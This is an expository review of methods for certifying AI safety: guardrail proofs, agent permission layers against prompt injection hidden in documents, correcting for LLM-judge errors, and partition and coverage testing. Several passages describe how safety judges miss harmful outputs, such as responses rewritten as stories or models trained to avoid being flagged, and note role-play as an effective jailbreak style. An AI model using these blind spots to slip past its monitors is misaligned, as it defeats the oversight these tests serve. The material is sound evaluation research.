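A proof about the guardrail would reduce the need to trust it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues attempted such proofs for three guardrails that they had trained to recognise toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Robustness proofs for text are limited because nobody has a useful measure of distance between texts and because the bounds become loose in deep transformers. The paper therefore defines the property to be proved on the guardrail's internal representation of the text instead of on the text itself. This representation is a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_d$ in which texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together.

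The last step of such a guardrail is simple. It computes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 with a function that always increases. Let $w_i$ be the weight of $h_i$, and suppose that each $h_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The sum is lowest when every number with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every number with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

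$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i \,:\, w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{i \,:\, w_i < 0} w_i u_i.$$

If even this gives a score above the guardrail's threshold, the guardrail flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time.

Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 toxic texts. For all three guardrails, both a single box and a set of smaller ones contained points that the guardrail would not flag. This is unsurprising, because some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes had scores as low as 0.002, and ordinary testing would have found those failures too.

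They then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same representations, and calculated what share of the modelled harmful probability lay above the threshold. At the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless texts, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The ranking was different in testing, where the Llama guardrail flagged all 100 toxic texts and the GPT-2 guardrail flagged 85.

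The percentages describe the fitted distributions, not the share of real toxic texts that the guardrails would catch. For Llama, the fit ignored correlations between the numbers because 10,000 texts were too few to estimate them. The proofs also cover only the last layer, so they do not guarantee that a newly worded insult will produce a representation in the modelled region.

### Permission layers for agents

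An agent acts through tools, such as functions that send an email or transfer money, and a permission layer checks each call before the tool runs. A list of permitted tools is rarely enough. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), an agent that is permitted to use a function that sends money can pay anyone. *Trident* (2026) therefore also checks the details of each call. Its policy can record who sent an email and permit a reply only to that person.

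*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) provides a permission layer whose core functions have proofs in Lean. In its main example, an agent has to remove the private fields from a report and email the rest to Alice once. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a document that the agent reads. Before the email tool runs, the layer checks that the text came from the function that removes private fields, that the address came from the company directory, and that the agent has not already tried to send the report. The agent cannot get around these checks with a persuasive argument, because the layer only compares stored records.

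The proofs assume that the tools work as described, the directory is correct and the layer handles one call at a time. They also depend on several pieces of ordinary software, including the Python code that translates the policy for the proved core.

The policy can also be wrong. The first version of the report policy required only that the text be public, so the agent could send Alice unrelated public text. Requiring the text to come from the function that removes private fields fixed this, but the agent could still run that function on a document written by an attacker and send the result. Another rule blocked that and still permitted all six legitimate ways of doing the task. The layer enforced each version correctly. Similarly, the guarantee in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) holds only if the owner's policy accurately states the intended limit.

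Making a policy more permissive can also break existing tasks. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under one permission and file A once under another, and the layer uses the first permission that fits. If the owner extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and the agent can no longer delete B, though it can now delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues' checks certified all 21 of the policy changes in their test set that kept existing tasks working, and none of the 30 that broke one. But the checks also pass a change that raises the limit on sending the report from one email to two, even though the original policy was meant to prevent a second email.

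### Cheaper proofs about the surrounding software

Restriction is a more attractive strategy if developers can verify the restricting software without much effort. Formal verification used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in work with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to the compiled code and show that programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 test programs and hold for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of the computer.

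This helps with the software around a model. If the code that reads an agent's tool calls has a memory error, an attacker might use a malformed call to bypass every check that follows. A proof can rule out such errors, but it gives no information about what the model will write.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to choose what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. For a permission layer, the specification is the policy, and Alice's report needed three versions of it.

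### Free text inside a permitted action

An agent that is allowed to send an email is also allowed to write it. If the body can be 128 tokens long, the agent has about 10^654 emails to choose from. A layer can prove that an email goes to the right colleague, but the email may still contain false figures or ask the colleague to transfer money to a criminal.

The developer can replace free text with a few templates, which restores the guarantee but prevents the agent from answering unexpected questions. Alternatively, the developer can run the text through a guardrail, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the guardrail. Letting the agent run code widens the output space further, because a program can do anything the machine allows.

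Restriction therefore works best when the harm depends on something a program can check, such as an amount, a recipient or a number of attempts. A $100 limit on each payment applies whatever the agent intends, although the agent can still spend a lot by making many payments. When the harm depends on the meaning of a text, the restriction has to remove the text or rely on a judge.

### What the restrictions cost

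Researchers have measured some of the cost in speed and usefulness.

| Restriction | Measure | Less restricted | More restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Response time on school maths problems | 1 | 3.6 to 8.2 times as long |
| VALID, bound of 10^-5 | Medical questions answered correctly | 73.4% | 66.7% |
| VALID, bound of 10^-10 | Medical questions answered correctly | 73.4% | 47.7% |
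| BERT guardrail, lower threshold | Harmless texts blocked | 6% | 59% |
| GPT-2 guardrail, lower threshold | Harmless texts blocked | 25% | 83% |

The response times come from *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026). The guardrails' lower threshold is the one at which they flag all 100 toxic test texts. Using it raises the share of modelled harm above the threshold to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2, but the guardrails then block most harmless texts, which makes them of little use.

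Some of the drawbacks of constrained decoding are engineering problems. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that a leading tool timed out after 24 hours on a complex grammar, and presents a method that handles such workloads with almost no added time. It also reports that constraints improved the accuracy of small models and of models writing in an unfamiliar programming language, so a restriction can make a system more useful.

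In VALID's formula, a tighter bound requires a lower $k$, which rejects more correct answers along with the off-topic ones. Emde and colleagues suggest that a larger guide might reduce the loss of correct answers, but they did not test one.

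## Can a judge reduce open-ended output to pass or fail?

The sampling bounds assume a correct judge. For a digit classifier, the judge only has to compare labels, but a generator usually writes new text, which the judge has to interpret. People are too slow and expensive to read every response in a large test, so testers mostly use a second language model as the judge. If that model makes more mistakes on longer or more technical texts, output size affects the result. Anyone who claims that output size makes no difference therefore needs a way to measure the judge's errors and correct for them.

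### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unacceptable outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If a model's failure rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$ of the model's outputs.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a target $a$:

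1. People label a small random sample of the model's outputs, and the judge labels the same outputs. The comparison gives estimates of the TPR and FPR.
2. The tester converts the target into the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the model failed at exactly the target rate: $a' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,a$.
3. The judge alone labels a much larger sample. The model passes if the flagged share is below a threshold $c$, which is lower than $a'$ to allow for estimation error.

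If the judge labels $n$ outputs, and people found $m_1$ unacceptable and $m_0$ acceptable outputs in the small sample, the threshold at 95% confidence is

$$c = a' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a'(1-a')}{n} + \frac{a^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}.$$

The three terms under the root measure the uncertainty in the flagged share, the TPR and the FPR. The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and is meant to give a model exactly at the target a 5% chance of passing.

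### A worked example

Suppose the target is 1% and, in the human-labelled sample, the judge flags 9 of 10 unacceptable outputs and 20 of 1,000 acceptable ones. Its estimated true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate 2%, so the converted target is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%. With 10,000 judged outputs, the threshold is about 2.1%.

The judge mistakenly flags 2.0% of a flawless model's outputs, so even that model barely passes. The table gives four models' approximate chances of passing if the judge's true error rates are 90% and 2%. The tester estimates these rates from 1,010 human labels in the third column and knows them exactly in the last.

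| True failure rate | Share the judge flags | Chance of passing, rates estimated | Chance of passing, rates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 60% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 50% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 2.44% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 2.88% | 3% | 5% |

Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap". In this example, 84% of the variance under the square root comes from estimating the FPR from only 20 false alarms, so judging more outputs would barely help.

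The same judge cannot certify a target of 0.1%. The converted target is 2.09% and the threshold is 1.3%, but the judge flags 2.0% of a flawless model's outputs. A flawless model would pass only if the human labels overestimated the judge's FPR, so it has about a 5% chance of passing. A model exactly at the limit has about a 3% chance, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the test would need about 70,000 human labels on acceptable outputs to give a flawless model a 50% chance of passing. Without the judge, 2,995 human labels with no failures would be enough to certify the target.

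Feng and colleagues prove a general condition for when the judge helps. With unlimited judged outputs and a large human-labelled sample, their test passes good models more often than a test on the human labels alone if and only if

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\frac{a^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{\theta} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-\theta}\right].$$

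For a target of 1% and a true failure rate of 0.5%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.2, so the tester would do better to ignore the judge. The judge would become useful only if its false positive rate fell from 2% to about 0.2%. When failures are rare, a judge helps only if its false positive rate is below the failure rate being measured.

A tester can deal with the judge's false alarms by having people reread whatever it flags. If they read the roughly 200 flagged outputs of a flawless model and find no real failures, the false alarms no longer matter. The remaining uncertainty is how many failures the judge missed. Combining Clopper-Pearson bounds on the TPR and the rate of confirmed failures gives an upper bound of 0.07% on the failure rate, which meets the 0.1% target. This bound holds only if the ten known failures, nine of which the judge caught, resemble the failures of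 the model being tested.

### Is the guarantee exact?

Feng and colleagues say that their test controls the risk of passing a bad model for finite samples, even though the judge's error rates are estimates. But the test's threshold uses a bell-curve approximation, and their theorem limits the risk to 5% plus a remainder. The remainder shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size, but the theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality. One over the square root of ten is 0.32, so with ten unacceptable outputs the remainder could be large.

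Suppose a judge never flags an acceptable output and catches 90% of unacceptable ones. It has a 35% chance of catching all ten unacceptable outputs in the human-labelled sample. The estimated TPR is then 100%, and the formula gives this estimate no uncertainty, because TPR × (1 − TPR) is zero. With a million judged outputs and a target failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.98%. A model that fails 1.05% of the time passes, because the judge flags 0.945% of its outputs. The risk of passing a bad model is therefore about 35% instead of 5%.

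The paper says the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the human-labelled sample is extremely small, and suggests using Clopper-Pearson bounds in those cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) already uses such an exact bound for the failure rate among the cases its method selects. In the worked example, a tester could compute exact bounds for the TPR, the FPR and the flagged share, and divide the 5% error among them. If the judge flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.2%, so the exact bounds do not support the pass that the approximate test would give at a target of 1%.

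### Experiments and a constrained alternative

Feng and colleagues ran the test on simulated data, on two sets of comments labelled for toxicity or hate speech, and on responses from the small language model Alpaca-7B that humans had labelled for safety. The risk of passing a bad model stayed around or below 5%. With an accurate judge, the test passed good models much more often than a test using only the human labels. This advantage disappeared in a simulation where the judge flagged half of all acceptable outputs.

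The simulations used a target of 25% with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, so they are evidence about common failures. An alternative method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better. It takes the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much more or less often the judge flags outputs in the large sample than in the human-labelled one. Neither method did as well as a test with known judge error rates.

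*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrowing the gap by limiting the error rates that the calculation may consider. The method looks for the combination of failure rate, TPR and FPR that makes all the observed labels most probable, while keeping the TPR and FPR within ranges that the human labels make plausible. These limits prevent a handful of unusual labels from producing an extreme estimate. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group.

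On the toxic comments and the Alpaca responses, the first version reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%. The grouped version reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The estimates are better, but the method does not certify that the failure rate is below a limit. It also derives the ranges from human labels and then reuses those labels, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge their theory does not cover.

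Their theory covers the case where the tester assumes fixed values for the judge's error rates, and shows that wrong values cause a bias that more data cannot remove. If the tester assumes a false positive rate (FPR) of 3% when it is really 2%, a model that fails 1% of the time looks flawless on the judged outputs alone, because the judge flags only 2.88% of them, less than the 3% the tester would expect from a flawless model. At a failure rate of 1%, a small error in the assumed FPR causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed true positive rate (TPR).

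### Longer and more specialised outputs

Whether judges do worse on longer texts depends on the task and the judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with experts on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. It divided each of six datasets into four groups by length and tested four strong judges. Accuracy generally fell with length in three datasets but showed no steady decline in the others. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that judges were worse at checking whether longer responses were supported by source documents, but the drop was mainly in one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a small check of 500 individual facts, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reported accuracy of 92% on short answers and 94% on long ones. Checking a long answer one fact at a time may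 avoid much of the difficulty.

Judging specialised content is a clearer problem. When Chen and colleagues asked judges which of two medical reviews was more insightful, the judges agreed with the experts about half the time, no better than chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had a language model grade legal judgments written for a Polish qualifying exam. Its grades differed substantially from those of human examiners and favoured length and conventional style. It sometimes gave fatally flawed answers nearly passing grades.

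Chen and colleagues also found that judges checking the final answers of long reasoning were right 55% of the time without a reference answer and 82% of the time with one. So judges are more accurate when they can compare an answer with a known correct one, much as a tester compares a classifier's output with a label.

A judge's average accuracy can hide how difficult ambiguous cases are. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges using a basic prompt graded 97% of all answers correctly but only 62% of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous answers accounted for 359 of the judges' 406 errors. Longer instructions with examples raised accuracy on these answers only to 66%.

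All of these studies measured quality or correctness. Safety may be harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as safe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges largely applied their own standard of safety even when told to apply a different policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting the policy changed about 3% of verdicts for several judges on the larger of two datasets. A change of that size could easily decide the result of a test with a target of 1%.

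A judge that does badly on long texts may also make more of its errors on failing responses, which matter most. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, failing responses were generally longer than passing ones, often because the model had elaborated on a risky request.

### Failures that the judge misses

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the human-labelled outputs as on the test outputs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) show in *Know Thy Judge* that a change of style can be enough to alter these rates. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in different styles. When it rewrote them as stories, the human labels stayed the same, but one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and its FPR fell from 22% to 14%. Two other judges also missed more harmful responses, while a fourth missed slightly fewer.

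Suppose a tester measures the first judge's error rates on the original responses, then tests a model that writes stories, 20% of which are harmful. The judge flags 24% of the stories. Correcting for the measured error rates, including a 22% false-alarm rate, gives an estimated failure rate of 3%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy also varies with the model being tested, the type of harm and the method of attack. Using several judges only partly solves this, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about missed failures.

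Missed failures are the more serious problem for a safety claim. Suppose a model fails on 10% of its outputs, and the judge from the worked example misses every failure. The judge still wrongly flags 2% of the other outputs, or 1.8% of the total, which is below the 2.1% threshold. It would flag 2% of a flawless model's outputs, so the failing model is more likely to pass.

Such a mismatch can arise without deception. If the judge is also the system's guardrail, as in C-SafeGen, or if the developer trains the model to avoid being flagged, the remaining failures are mainly ones the judge cannot recognise. A guardrail that catches 90% of failures can still reduce a failure rate of 1% to about 0.1%, but it cannot reliably measure the failures that remain.

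Feng and colleagues avoid this by drawing the human-labelled outputs at random from the model being tested. But 10 failures in 1,010 random outputs already suggest a failure rate of about 1%, with an upper bound of 1.7% from the human labels alone. A much safer model would produce few failures or none, so the tester could not estimate the TPR. The tester could borrow failures from another model or provoke them with attacks, but would then have to assume that the judge catches the tested model's own failures as often as it catches these.

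### Noisy labels for classifiers

Those who think output size makes no difference can reply that classifiers have the same problem. People mislabel pictures too, and if 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a flawless classifier appears to fail 1% of the time. Feng and colleagues point out that label noise distorts benchmark scores, and they apply the same correction to classifiers as to a generator.

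In one of their examples, a hate-speech classifier with only two possible outputs has a true error rate of 41%, against a target of 30%. The human-labelled sample contained 25 tweets. In this sample, the judge rejected about 53% of the classifier's correct answers, which raised the converted target to 67%. In the large sample, it rejected only 45% of all answers, so the classifier wrongly passed. Having only two labels does not settle whether a tweet is hate speech, which is as open to dispute as whether a chatbot's advice is harmful.

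A classifier can also share its judge's errors. If the people who label the training and test data make the same mistake, the classifier can learn that mistake and be scored as correct for repeating it.

The labels used to test a classifier can be corrected once and reused. If a flawless digit classifier disagrees with 100 labels in a set of 10,000 pictures, a person can recheck those 100 pictures, and the corrected labels can be used to test every later classifier. But a new language model writes new responses to the same prompts, so the judge has to interpret them afresh, and the tester can't assume that the judge's error rates are still the same.

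## Do coverage measures and input partitions say anything about untested behaviour?

Even a perfect judge can assess only the responses that a test produces. A tester who draws inputs at random can use statistics to infer from those responses how the system behaves on untested inputs. Many testers instead choose their inputs deliberately. They list the kinds of input a system may receive, test each kind, and take a full set of passes as evidence that the system is safe on all other inputs.

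### Partition testing and random testing

In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes that should each contain inputs the system handles alike, then tests one or more inputs from each class. For a tax chatbot, the classes might be questions about income tax, property tax and inheritance tax. If the chatbot handles all questions in a class equally well, testing one question from each class is enough to find every problem.

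Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if a program succeeds on all of its members or fails on all of them. Testers rarely know whether their classes are homogeneous, because that depends on where the undiscovered failures are. So the useful comparison is between partition testing with non-homogeneous classes and the same number of random tests.

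Let $\theta_i$ be the failure rate in class $i$, and suppose the tester runs $n_i$ tests there. The chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i},$$

compared with $1-(1-\theta)^n$ for $n$ random tests of a system with an overall failure rate of $\theta$.

Suppose a tester can run 100 tests on a system that fails on 0.2% of all inputs in use. One class of inputs makes up 90% of use and another makes up 10%. If all the failures lie in the small class, its failure rate is 2%. If they all lie in the large class, its failure rate is about 0.22%. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

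| Location of the failures | 100 random tests | 50 tests per class | 90 tests in the large class, 10 in the small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small class | 18% | 64% | 18% |
| Large class | 18% | 10.5% | 18% |

The even split gives the small class five times its proportional share of the tests. This makes testing much better at finding failures in that class and worse at finding them elsewhere.

Hamlet and Taylor ran simulations to see how often partition testing would outperform random testing. They started from a 1984 model by Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos, in which 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing no matter how they varied the failure rates within this model. Partition testing did much better only when failures were concentrated in classes that random tests seldom reached. Making the classes more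 homogeneous made surprisingly little difference.

They concluded that testers should divide inputs according to where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code written by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code changed late in the project. Partition testing is also the only practical way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare for random tests to find.

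Tests that are good at finding failures are often poor evidence of reliability. Once the programmer has fixed the faults found in a class of inputs that seemed likely to fail, further passes in that class provide little information about ordinary use. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however well the tester chose the classes.

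### Proportional sampling

The last column of the table shows proportional sampling, in which each class's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, report a proof that this is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are.

One direction of the proof is short. If class $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the inputs and receives $n w_i$ tests, the chance that every test passes is

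$$\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n w_i} = \left(\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{w_i}\right)^n.$$

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, which here is $\sum_i w_i(1-\theta_i) = 1-\theta$. So the chance of a clean run is at most $(1-\theta)^n$, the chance under random testing. Any other allocation gives some class less than its share, so it does worse than random testing if the only failures are a few in that class.

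The theorem defines a class's share by the number of inputs in it. A tester who wants to know about failures in use can instead define the share by how often users send inputs from that class, provided the tests within each class also follow real usage.

This result lets a tester derive an upper bound on the failure rate from a partition test with no failures. If 100 tests are split in proportion to use and all pass, the bound at 95% confidence is 3.0%, the same as for 100 random tests. With the even split, the bound rises to 5.2%, because the large class makes up 90% of use and its 50 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% there. But the even split also gives a bound of 5.8% for the small class, where the ten passes from a proportional split would give a bound of 26%. The better split therefore depends on whether the tester is making a claim about all users or a minority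 of them.

Proportional sampling improves only modestly on random testing. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers planted errors in published programs, divided the inputs into equal classes, and ran one test from each class. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

The shares also rarely come out as whole numbers of tests. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with one test per class, then repeatedly adding a test to the class with the lowest ratio of tests to inputs. A tester can also use this ratio to find the most under-tested class in an existing test suite.

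### Coverage inside the network

Programmers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run. A line that no test has run is an obvious gap in the testing. Neural networks have no equivalent of an unrun line, because every calculation uses almost all of the network.

In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced a substitute called neuron coverage in their testing tool DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Measuring it requires access to the network's internals, but testers can use it to decide whether a behavioural test suite is varied enough.

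In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising a test suite's neuron coverage did not help it find more faults, although higher coverage was supposed to do so.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested coverage measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They compared seven measures, from the original neuron coverage to recent ones based on relationships between neurons. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made small changes to the spelling or wording. Some changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the model give a wrong answer, while others, such as "Htow" for "How", left the answer unchanged. If coverage reflects errors, adding the first kind of text to the test suite should raise coverage much more than adding the second.

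On average, misclassified texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless changes did. For models like BERT, with a high threshold, misclassified texts raised neuron coverage by 2.6 percentage points and harmless changes raised it by 2.4. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model misclassified them.

With a low threshold, the 5,000 original texts covered 100% of BERT's neurons. A tester would have seen complete coverage and no failures, even though changing a few letters could make the model fail. A higher threshold keeps coverage below 100%, but then the tester has no natural point at which to call it complete.

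The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with suites made from slightly altered copies of a few texts. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the suites correctly in 26 of 33 cases. It also correctly identified which suites were better balanced between categories in 30 of 33 cases. So low coverage can be a sign that a suite is repetitive, but high coverage is weak evidence that the suite would expose errors.

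Variety is also a poor guide to safety testing if much of it is irrelevant, as when someone adds requests for recipes and holiday plans to a suite of harmful requests. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring only internal activity related to harm. The method records activity in the model's middle layers on 100 harmful prompts and finds the 64 directions along which that activity varies most. A test suite's coverage depends on how strongly its prompts activate these directions, separately and in combination. RACC combines six such measures.

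They evaluated it on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They started with a suite of harmful prompts from the SorryBench benchmark, added different kinds of prompts, and measured the change in coverage. One kind was successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse.

| Prompts added to the suite | Average change in RACC | Average change in five neuron-level measures |
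|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |
| Rephrased versions of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |

Wei and colleagues made the suite worse by replacing some of its harmful prompts with harmless ones. The neuron-level measures rose the most, by about 17%, while RACC fell by about 5%.

RACC is therefore a better tool for removing useless prompts from a safety test. But its directions come from the 100 prompts the tester started with. If none of those prompts concerns a particular harm, the measure may have no direction for it, and a suite can score well without testing that harm. The score also describes the prompts, so two models could have similar coverage and very different failure rates.

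### A grid of harms and writing styles

Testers without access to a model's internals can divide prompts by their content and form. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, use a grid with three dimensions:

- 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse, financial crime and self-harm
- 6 writing styles, such as slang, role-play and misspelled text
- 5 persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert or an authority

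This gives 420 combinations. A language model writes three prompts for each, or 1,260 in total, and another judges the responses. The grid corrects a fault of safety datasets, which often contain many prompts about some harms and few about others. In one dataset, only one of 839 entries about drugs mentioned fentanyl.

Ugarte and colleagues tested seven models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, and compared ASTRAL's results with those from 1,260 prompts in an existing dataset. On five of the seven models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions found more than twice as many failures as the dataset did. The improvement was smaller on the other two, and on Llama 3 one version found 56 failures, fewer than the dataset's 59.

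This comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid, because the model that wrote the prompts also had 20 prompts per category that had already caused failures, and one version could search for recent news. A more direct comparison is between versions with and without examples of each style and persuasion technique. Adding the examples raised the number of failures from 267 to 368 on Mistral and from 216 to 271 on GPT-3.5. It also raised the number on two other models, but lowered it slightly on the remaining three.

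The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. In a separate check, the judge wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe responses. At that rate, a model that gave only safe responses would appear to fail about 30 of 1,260 tests. One version of ASTRAL reported 21 failures on Llama 2, so all of them could have been false alarms.

The grid did help locate weaknesses. Role-play was the most effective style on five of the seven models when the prompt writer could search the news, while the choice of persuasion technique made little difference. A developer can use a pattern like this to decide where to test next, as Hamlet and Taylor recommended for suspicious code.

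Three tests per combination are too few to show that any one combination is safe. By the usual formula, three passes rule out only failure rates above 63%. Ruling out a rate of 1% in each combination would take 299 passes in each, or 125,580 in total. Each new dimension multiplies that total, so testing in ten languages would take ten times as many.

Testers can save effort by covering only pairs of features, as Ugarte and colleagues allow. A suite of 84 prompts can include every pairing of harm with style, harm with persuasion technique, and style with persuasion technique. But it omits most of the 420 combinations of all three, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when a particular harm, style and technique appear together.

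The overall share of failures in the grid is not a failure rate in use either, because users do not send all 420 kinds of prompt equally often. Suppose a model fails on 12% of role-play prompts and never on the others. Role-play is one of six styles, so the model fails on 2% of the grid. If only 1% of users' prompts involve role-play, the failure rate in use is 0.12%. A tester who knows how often each kind of prompt occurs can correct for this by computing

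$$\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i,$$

where $w_i$ is now the share of real prompts in combination $i$. The prompts within each combination also have to resemble the ones that users write. Prompts that a language model has written to provoke failures probably do not.

### Do members of a class behave alike?

All of these methods work best when the test result for one member of a class predicts the results for the others well. A text and its slightly altered copies form about as narrow a class as any tester would define, but even that class can contain both passes and failures. Starting from correctly classified texts, Ren and colleagues produced as many misclassified variants as there were texts, and as many again that left the answer unchanged.

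The result shows that passing a test on one text does not guarantee correct behaviour on close variants of it. The programs that altered the texts were searching for changes that would cause an error, so we cannot infer from this result how often an ordinary misspelling would cause one.

A generator can also pass and then fail on the same prompt. Ugarte and colleagues gave ASTRAL's judge the same 706 responses 20 times. It recognised an average of 317 of the 353 unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of about 4 across runs. Even a class that contains a single prompt may therefore not be homogeneous.

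Even when a model's answers vary only slightly between tries, repeating each question can reveal failures on many more questions. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, independently of its other tries. A tester who asks every question once will see failures on about 3% of them, but one who asks five times will see at least one failure on about 14%.

Dividing a deterministic classifier's inputs into smaller groups makes its behaviour within each group more uniform, but at the finest division each group contains one input, so the tester has to test every input. A generator would also need repeated trials of each input, because the same input can produce different outputs.

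### Covering the outputs

A tester can also try to cover a system's outputs. For the digit classifier, this means checking that every label from 0 to 9 has appeared at least once. The tester can go further and draw a table with a row for each correct digit and a column for each label. Ten of its 100 cells represent correct answers and the other 90 represent errors.

Hamlet and Taylor show why even this table does not lead to a proof. Their example program reads the lengths of a triangle's three sides and prints the triangle's type. The program is correct exactly when every error cell in its table is empty. A tester can easily show that one correct cell is occupied by entering an equilateral triangle and seeing the program print "equilateral". But the tester doesn't know which inputs would land in an error cell, so failing to find such an input does not show that the cell is empty.

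The table is still useful because the classifier comes with a complete list of labels, and the table includes them all. If no test has produced the label 7, or if the suite has no pictures of a 7, the tester can see the gap.

A generator has no usable list of this kind. There are 10^654 possible responses of 128 tokens, and a million different responses would cover about one in 10^648 of them, so the tester has to group responses into categories. If a judge sorts them into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the tester wants to show that the second category is empty, which is the original problem.

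More detailed categories let testers report which harms a model has produced, but a harm nobody thought of does not appear as an empty category. For example, ASTRAL's list has no separate category for ordinary medical advice, so a tester could fill all 420 combinations without asking about the dose of a prescribed medicine.

Output size therefore affects coverage. A tester can identify which labels on a short list have not appeared, but for open-ended text can find gaps only in a classification that somebody has chosen.

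### What a coarse division cannot detect

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of evaluation from a similar idea. It represents an evaluator by a partition of the inputs, in which two inputs belong to the same class if the evaluator cannot tell them apart. If $P(x)$ is what the evaluator perceives of input $x$, any verdict based on that perception has the form $g(P(x))$. Two inputs with the same $P(x)$ therefore get the same verdict, whatever $g$ is.

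The same reasoning applies to a coverage grid if $P(x)$ is the combination that prompt $x$ belongs to. Replacing a prompt with another from the same combination leaves coverage unchanged, even if the model answers the first safely and the second dangerously. ASTRAL's grid does not record language, so a suite written entirely in English can cover all 420 combinations even if the model is unsafe in Welsh.

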